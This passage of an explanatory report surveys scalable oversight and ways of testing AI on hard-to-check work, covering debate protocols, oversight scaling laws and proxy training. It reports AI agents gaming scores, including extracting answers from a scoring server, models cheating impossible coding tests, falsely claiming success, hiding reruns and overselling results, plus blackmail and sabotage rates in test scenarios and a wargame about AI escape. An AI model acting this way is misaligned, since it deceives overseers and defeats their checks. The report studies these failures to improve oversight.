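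When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was a fairly good guide to whether a judge was right, since judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time.

Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of another, a small Gemma model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who plans to use human judges can't rely on results from AI judges, or vice versa.

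Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them, and the questions were simple factual ones. According to their review of earlier studies, debate has helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and less reliably otherwise.

### Breaking a question into parts

A short exchange can't cover a million lines of code or a long proof. For such cases, Irving and colleagues proposed recursive debate, in which the debaters split a large claim into smaller ones and argue about only one of them.

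*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The first debater writes the code, and the second claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library of existing code. The first points to the library's documentation, and the second replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can then settle the argument by checking only which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

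Debate depends on the honest debater finding the error in a wrong argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right. She can then split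 that range again, and by the end the judge sees only a true claim and declares her the winner.

A wrong legal argument or a bad research plan could have the same structure, with many plausible parts and a flaw that nobody can locate. A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because many correct conclusions also need them.

### The prover-estimator reply

One way to avoid the problem is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) showed that an honest debater can win such a debate with a realistic amount of computing. But the argument may be far too long to write out for a large task.

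Brown-Cohen and colleagues then proposed a protocol that keeps the recursion but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. He only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until they reach one that a person can judge. In the last round, if Bob gave the part a probability $p$, Alice earns

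$$s\,(o - p)$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if she said the probability was too low and $-1$ if she said it was too high, and $o$ is 1 if the person finds the part true and 0 if not. Bob earns the opposite amount. Earlier rounds use a similar payment to check that the probabilities Bob gives for the smaller parts agree with the one he gave for the larger part.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, since nine of the ten parts are true. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1:

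$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Hiding the flaw no longer earns her anything on average.

But Bob could respond to a correct argument in the same way. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being true, he can deny it while giving each step a 99.9% chance of being true. An honest Alice can then show that he is off by only 0.001 on any step. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Formally, if the probability of error on each part is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of a wrong conclusion must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$ for some small number $\rho$.

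Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 1,000, and the protocol loses its advantage over checking every step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under these rules, if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every question about its parts correctly, she earns at least a fixed positive amount on average against any estimator. They also prove that if she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computing than hers and keeps her average reward close to what her share of correct answers would earn. This holds even if her argument is unstable, so instability can make the protocol reject true conclusions but doesn't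 make it accept false ones.

The proofs assume that people judge the final small questions correctly, so a bias in those judgements would carry through to the result. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split must have few parts. The proofs show that a good strategy for Bob exists, but they don't show that training would find it. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the error.

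Barnes doubts that the result solves the original problem. In a comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she wrote that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is telling honest arguments of that kind from dishonest ones, and the new protocol rejects both. Her objection seems fair. The protocol can protect a judge from some false conclusions, but we don't yet know how many important questions have stable arguments.

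Splitting a task also doesn't make every part easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts will still disagree about some parts of a research task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### When the overseen system is much stronger

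A technique that works when the model is slightly better than its judge may fail when the gap is larger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games between AI models in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger model should win about ten of every eleven direct contests. They then fitted lines to show how skill at each game rose with general ability.

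Oversight can also happen in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. This works only if every stage succeeds. The table shows the estimated chance of success across a 400-point gap, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
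| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

None of the four games gave the overseer a dependable check at this gap. The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing.

These percentages don't carry over to real work. The models were playing roles assigned by a prompt, and another model decided whether the AI in the wargame had escaped. The hidden code was often obvious to people, and the judges were AI models. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which replies users like, which is only a rough measure of ability.

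The slopes of the fitted lines are more useful to a tester. In the debates on one set of questions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender, but this was because stronger models were better at writing hidden code that worked. Their working code was no harder to detect. The effect of a growing gap in ability therefore depends on the task.

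A developer can look for the same pattern by having one group of judges check answers from a small, a medium and a large model, then comparing the false-acceptance rates on questions that all three models get wrong. If the rate rises with model size, the judges will probably do worse on the next, larger model. The developer should also repeat the test with fresh judges during training. If approval rises much faster than correctness, the developer should stop training on the judges' approval, even if the judges report that the answers are getting better.

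## Testing open-ended work that has no answer key

To measure how often judges accept wrong answers, a tester needs to know which answers are wrong. The tester can usually find this out for a mathematics problem, a program or a diagnosis. But people also want a model's help with research plans, company strategies and philosophical arguments, which have no answer key.

A hard exam question and a research question are difficult in different ways. Few people can solve a doctoral physics problem, but the examiner has the answer, and physicists who work through the problem will agree that the answer is correct. Suppose instead that a laboratory asks a model which of five experiments to run next. No one has written down what makes one choice better than another, and experienced scientists would rank the five differently. The laboratory will probably run only one or two, so it will never learn what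 the others would have found, and it may take years to learn whether the ones it ran were useful.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues use Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many tasks fall in between.

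Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge this reliably, so developers can train on their answers. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement of them is systematically flawed. A vote among many judges cancels out most random disagreement, but not an error that most of them share. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light waves travel through a medium called the ether. A model trained on their approval would have learned to say that the ether exists, even if many more physicists had rated its answers.

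Physicists corrected the mistake because they kept running experiments, including one by Michelson and Morley in 1887 that did not fit the theory. This kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with research on whether a new AI system is safe to release, where a mistake might be discovered only after a dangerous system has been released.

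Work that looks easy to check can also include decisions with no clear right answer. An agent that writes a program to test another model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to create, and how to interpret what the model does. It might also name the test file after the behaviour it is looking for, which would let the tested model work out what the test is about. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. So before choosing a test, a tester should list the decisions the work involves and mark the ones that somebody could check.

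### Training on a proxy

Bowkis and colleagues call the work a developer wants done the true task, and an easier-to-check task used to train for it the training proxy. Suppose a company wants a model to design clinical trials. It could train the model to predict the results of finished trials and check the predictions against the published figures. For this to work, three claims must hold:

- Models that predict results well also design good trials.
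- This link still holds when the model moves from its training cases to the ones it meets in use, such as a disease that no earlier trial covered.
- The model's skill itself survives the move.

Skill at predicting trial results would not carry over to designing trials if the model had only learned that trials from certain companies usually succeed. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move from training to use, because developers can keep training a model on the cases it is given after release. This works for predictions, since the results eventually come in. It is harder to see how it would work for designs, because a developer who can't score designs during training can't score them after release either.

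A developer would normally validate a proxy by training several copies of the model and checking whether the copies with higher proxy scores also do better on the true task. Here the company cannot reliably score trial designs. If it could, it could train on designs and would not need the proxy. It could ask reviewers to rate the designs, but that would only show whether better predictors write designs that reviewers like. Approval can rise while the work gets no better, as it did in the experiments on reading and programming.

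A proxy also inherits the faults of whatever it is built from. For example, training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests doesn't teach it to look for kinds of dishonesty that all those tests miss.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy, though neither is ready for this kind of work. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict which proxies will work, or they could find better ways to score the true task, perhaps through debate between AI systems.

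### The case for ever more checkable tasks

Some people expect that reinforcement learning on enough checkable tasks will make models good at uncheckable ones too. If they are right, developers don't need a carefully chosen proxy. Models' success at writing is not the strongest evidence for this view.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, trained models on mathematics problems that were either easy or hard to verify. A program compares each answer with a stored one. This works reliably for the easy-to-verify problems, but the program often fails to recognise correct answers to the hard-to-verify ones because they come in awkward formats. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 problems of one kind and tested it on both kinds. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on two sets of hard-to-verify problems. The combined reward adds a reward model's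 finer-grained scores to the program's verdict.

| Training problems | Reward | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | OctoThinker, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 47.1 | 27.0 |
| Easy to verify | Program only | 57.1 | 30.3 |
| Hard to verify | Program only | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Easy to verify | Combined | 66.3 | 32.6 |
| Hard to verify | Combined | 56.5 | 34.6 |

In three of the four comparisons, training on easy-to-verify problems gave better results on hard-to-verify ones than training on hard-to-verify problems did. That is good transfer, but these problems are hard to verify only in a narrow sense, because they all had known answers, which the researchers used for the final grading. The best checking program they tried rejected about a third of the correct answers to such problems and accepted none of the wrong ones. Training on hard-to-verify problems probably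 did worse partly because the model got no reward for some correct answers. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, judges also reward answers that don't deserve it, and this experiment doesn't test for that.

Another of their results comes closer to testing work without an answer key. Reward models for mathematics mostly learn from problems that a program can check, and Tao and colleagues used one to judge 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems. With a lenient cutoff, it accepted 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones. With the strictest cutoff they tried, it accepted 62% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones. The scores helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on these problems, but a solver trained on the scores alone would have been rewarded for many wrong answers.

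Tests of research judgement have also shown fast progress. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) describes TasteVal, which gave 20 models eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments, a coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched a standard set by the best attempts of 24 specialists while using less than half the computing. Since December 2025, the computing that leading models need to reach a given result has roughly halved every three months. Choosing experiments takes judgement, so these results support the optimistic view. But the test's designers picked problems that give quick, easily checked results, and the models didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying.

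How easily work can be checked is not the only thing that affects how well models do it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In its breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users, although such code is probably easier to test.

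Training on checkable tasks may also teach models to pass the check by other means when they can't do the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. The developers could recognise these failures because they knew that the tasks had no honest solution. Someone who gives a model an open-ended task usually doesn't know whether an honest solution exists.

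### Moving a method away from the task it was tuned on

A tester can measure how far success on a gradable problem carries over by trying a method that does well on it on other problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports such an experiment, in which AI agents invented the methods. The Anthropic team gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak-to-strong problem. A small Qwen model labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, and a larger one had to learn from those imperfect labels. The agents ran their own experiments, shared what they found, and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

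Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, started from contrast-consistent search, the technique that looks for truth without labels. It gave more weight to training examples where the resulting probe agreed with the weak labels. It then adjusted the larger model to be confident in its preferences and to keep them when the two replies swapped places.

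The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new data, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was still twice the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the larger model gave before any training, which were much weaker on code.

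A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, was less successful. One of the agents' top methods gained 0.5 points, which could easily have been noise. The method needs the untrained model to have a fairly clear preference between two replies, and Sonnet 4's preferences on production data were too weak. The researchers tried only one method, and they think a better way of drawing out those preferences might have helped. Still, the 0.97 result alone would have led people to expect a much larger gain.

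#### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. On the code data, agents ran the programs against tests they had written. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. Some trained many copies with different random starting values and kept whichever happened to score best.

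Agents even extracted correct answers from the scoring server. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the weak supervisor gets 60% right, and a model trained on correct labels gets 80%. One more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005. An agent can change its answer to one question, resubmit, and tell which answer was right by whether the score rises or falls. The agents did this for the questions they were least sure about.

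None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but the researchers had the correct labels and could inspect any method with a suspiciously high score. Most testers of open-ended work lack that advantage.

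For code, the researchers tried to catch the shortcuts by training on easy and medium problems and holding back harder ones, but the shortcuts that worked on the easier problems also worked on the harder ones. An easy-to-hard test can therefore miss a shortcut if the easy and hard cases come from the same collection. The researchers recommend tuning on several datasets and running the final test on entirely new ones.

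A follow-up that Anthropic reported in August 2026 came closer to this advice. Agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users, and typically tuned each method on three to five sets of test questions. The best methods also worked on question sets the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while six safety researchers' methods closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas.

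Transfer to a production model also improved. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its gap, compared with 72% for the released model. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. It found most of them by reading the agents' written reasoning, which might not reveal cheating by future models. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment could cover only the kinds of bad behaviour that somebody had already built a test for.

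### Training on the test's own kind of case

Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is also hard to score. A developer can write test scenarios, but they stand in for a much wider range of situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training targets the test scenarios themselves. The tests put an AI agent in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases.

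They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced better examples, in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on scenarios like the test did not lower the rate of bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes the warning sign and leaves most of the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it behaved badly in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

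Another dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user describes their own ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice based on the principles Anthropic has set out for Claude. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced bad behaviour on the test as much as training on the largest set of scenarios, which took about 85 million tokens. It also improved results on an older version of the broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles more closely, the rate of bad behaviour on the test rose to 19%.

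Training on written descriptions of the principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories were unrelated to blackmail.

These results give some hope for open-ended work, because training on principles carried over to situations that were not in the training data. But Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data using the same test scenarios, so the lowest rates partly reflect that selection. The audits cover a finite set of situations, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that none of their tests would detect. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if the training encouraged that.

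### Work that experts can grade

Since the true task can't be scored, a tester needs proxies, which are similar tasks whose results somebody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues suggest work that specialists can judge well and other people can't, which allows a sandwiching experiment on open-ended work. The tester can also train a model on a proxy and have specialists grade the result.

Finding the right specialists is the main difficulty. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) solved it by asking researchers to grade an agent's attempt at a question they had just spent months on. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, so agents could not look up the findings online or draw on them from training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days,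 $3,000 for model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents did all the engineering without help and chose research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, used less than half of their budget for model use, and ignored instructions about paper length.

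The agents had asked AI reviewers for feedback throughout. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool and cited its verdict in their final reports. The agent's own reviews of one paper were mostly "weak reject", while the human experts rejected it outright. A tester using only AI graders would have seen the same problems listed but a milder verdict.

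These grades may be biased. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. Mixing in drafts that people wrote in the same amount of time, without telling the graders which were which, would reduce the bias. A second agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions, so the software around the first model probably didn't cause the failures. Newer models may do better, and the researchers can repeat the test with new unpublished papers.

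Ordinary peer review is a weaker alternative. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Those figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees accepting a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of being accepted by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 40 will be.

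Experts grade more consistently when they agree in advance on what to look for. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded models on its staff's regular work, including planning research projects, against the standards it applies to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses 15 open problems from published science papers. The agent receives a paper with its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work suggested by the paper's author. It returns a new paper with code and logs. Graders apply one list of criteria for that direction and another for integrity. Scoring integrity separately is sensible because a well-written paper can describe work the agent did not do.

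### Finished research the model has not seen

Completed research is another kind of stand-in. If a project finished after the model's training data ended, the tester knows the outcome, which the training data doesn't include.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Epoch AI built around a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper on that technique, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

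On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain over the existing technique. But it made training much slower, and it achieved only 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after the same amount of training time. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and the human method 60, Sol's would score 51.5. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

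Both models' reports overstated their results. Both models had rerun nearly identical training several times and kept the best outcome, and their written reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If a useless method scores 50 on average and individual runs typically vary by 2 points, the best of ten runs will score about 53, a false gain of 3 points.

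The reports also described mechanisms that had very little effect and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. Most of their statements were true, so someone who read only the reports could have believed the models had succeeded. The researchers found the problems by checking the logs and the models' reasoning. For open-ended work, a tester should grade the record of what the agent did as well as the final report, and rerun the main experiment with new random seeds.

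Contamination is the main weakness of this kind of stand-in. Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning it. A finished project therefore works as a test only for models whose training data ended before the project became public.

Published research also leaves out most of what went wrong. Checking whether a model proposes the winning idea is an unreliable test, because that idea may have been the obvious choice and a different proposal may be a good one that nobody tried. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving the model the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project up to some point in the middle, and asking it to continue. The tester can then see whether it pursues an approach that the researchers later recognised as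 a dead end.

### Forecasts that resolve later

A forecast is hard to judge at first, but a tester can score it once the outcome is known. For example, experts may disagree for months about whether a drug will work before a trial settles the question. The tester can ask a model for probabilities now and score them later, or ask an older model about events that happened after its training data ended.

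A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose a model can be right only 70% of the time. If it gives 70% every time, its average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it gives 90% to sound convincing, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. A person reading its arguments might well prefer the more confident version.

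The tester needs a fair number of questions. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 independent questions will usually get 72 to 88 of them right, so a smaller set reveals little about overconfidence. Questions that depend on the same event provide little more evidence than a single question. Bowkis and colleagues propose including related events on purpose, to test whether a model accounts for how one outcome changes the odds of another.

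Forecasting tests only part of what people want from open-ended work. A model could predict the results of other people's experiments accurately and still have no good ideas for new ones. The events must also resolve clearly within a reasonable time, which excludes many strategic questions and nearly all philosophical ones.

### Comparing proxies before relying on one

A tester can use these stand-ins to compare training proxies. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this with an older model, because researchers have completed more work since its training data ended.

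Suppose the true task is planning experiments. The tester trains one copy of the model to predict the results of published experiments, trains another on exam questions about research methods, and gives a third no extra training. If there are enough plans already graded by specialists, a fourth copy trains on those. Each copy then writes plans for projects that finished after the training data ended, and specialists grade the plans without knowing which copy wrote them.

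| Copy | Specialists' grade, out of 100 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50 | – |
| Trained on examination questions | 51 | 10% |
| Trained to predict results | 58 | 80% |
| Trained on graded plans | 60 | 100% |

In this invented example, predicting results is the better proxy. The tester should also have the usual reviewers grade the same plans. If the reviewers prefer the plans from the copy trained on exam questions, a developer who relied on their approval would have chosen the wrong proxy.

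The comparison should include projects of several lengths. If training on predictions works well for projects that take a week and hardly at all for those that take six months, the developer has no reason to expect it to work for projects that take years.

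## Watching what happens when deployed models meet harder tasks

After deployment, users give a model tasks that testers didn't think of, and they tend to give it harder ones as they come to trust it. Few check the results as closely as a tester would. A developer relying on easy-to-hard generalization needs to know whether the model behaves worse when tasks are harder to do or harder to check.

### What one heavy user saw

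In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, left out problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and work that a program couldn't easily check.

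Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted partway through a job. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and ran no new tests. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

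He also used other AI models as reviewers. They caught many problems but often accepted the first model's write-up, and some missed cheating even when he told them to look for that exact kind. Their ratings could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. Prompts and reviews that he tailored to two related problems fixed roughly 80% of one and 50% of the other.

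Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check work during reinforcement learning. If the grader can see only how finished the work looks, a model may get more reward for quietly skipping a tricky part than for trying it and visibly failing. Training on human approval had a similar effect in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Greenblatt doubts that the models have a hidden plan, and thinks they have picked up habits that were rewarded in training.

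Some of Anthropic's observations fit this explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an early training version that had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. The model reasoned about what "the grader" would check, although nobody had mentioned one. In another case, a version without the usual safety training faced two conflicting requirements and favoured the one that a grader could verify. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning about graders during training in the final model.

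In April, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. His forecast is about tasks near the limit of what models can do at the time, so good results in 2027 on tasks that were hard for 2026 models would not be enough to confirm it.

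His account shows where to look for the failure, but it is weak evidence of how common the failure is. He often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on work that pushed their limits, which few users do. He also switched to different work at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't compare the two models cleanly. For many of his examples, he isn't sure whether the model behaved badly or just lacked skill.

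### Tasks that have no honest solution

A tester can measure overselling directly with an impossible task. Anthropic gives a model coding problems that it can't solve honestly and counts how often it tries to cheat the tests, then repeats the evaluation with an instruction not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blogger's summary, reproduces Anthropic's figures.

| Model | Cheating attempts, default | With an instruction not to cheat |
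|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 trials for each. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three trials and could easily be luck. Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% would be from 18 trials to 5, which is probably a real difference.

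The instruction doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that on impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

The 29% figure for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo gave a nearly final version of the model an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests of this kind. Apollo counted false reports and Anthropic counted attempts to cheat, so the two figures can't show which company's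 model is more honest.

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR estimates the length of task the model can complete at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counts the cheating, but it considers neither figure reliable.

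Anthropic's newer models did much better at reporting problems. In one test, the model analyses data using existing code, with a flaw planted in either the data or the code, such as broken measurements recorded as zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model pointed out the flaw every time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of another Anthropic card, reports a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

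These results support Greenblatt's forecast for problems that are easy to notice. But the testers knew what every flaw was, so the results are little help in predicting how the models behave on work nobody knows how to check.

Rates from ordinary use can also look reassuring. Anthropic reported "low rates of concerning behavior such as deception" when it released Opus 4.7. OpenAI took real coding sessions by its own staff and had GPT-5.5 continue them with simulated tools. Another model then rated the misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Of the continuations, 0.01% reached level 3 and none reached level 4.

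But if hard tasks are rare, a high failure rate on them barely changes the average, and the same is true of the rare weaknesses that an opponent looks for. To learn how a model behaves on hard tasks, a developer has to measure its failures on them separately.

### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Models also differ in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 6,000 expert-level questions and lets them decline to answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* explains how the firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

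$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures what a model does when it doesn't fully know the answer. In the spring of 2026 the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. On the public part of the same test, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Opus 4.8 but also gave 6% more wrong answers, because it declined less often.

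Guessing does more harm as questions get harder, even if the model guesses at the same rate. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers to easy questions and 30% of the answers to hard ones, and never gives a partly wrong answer.

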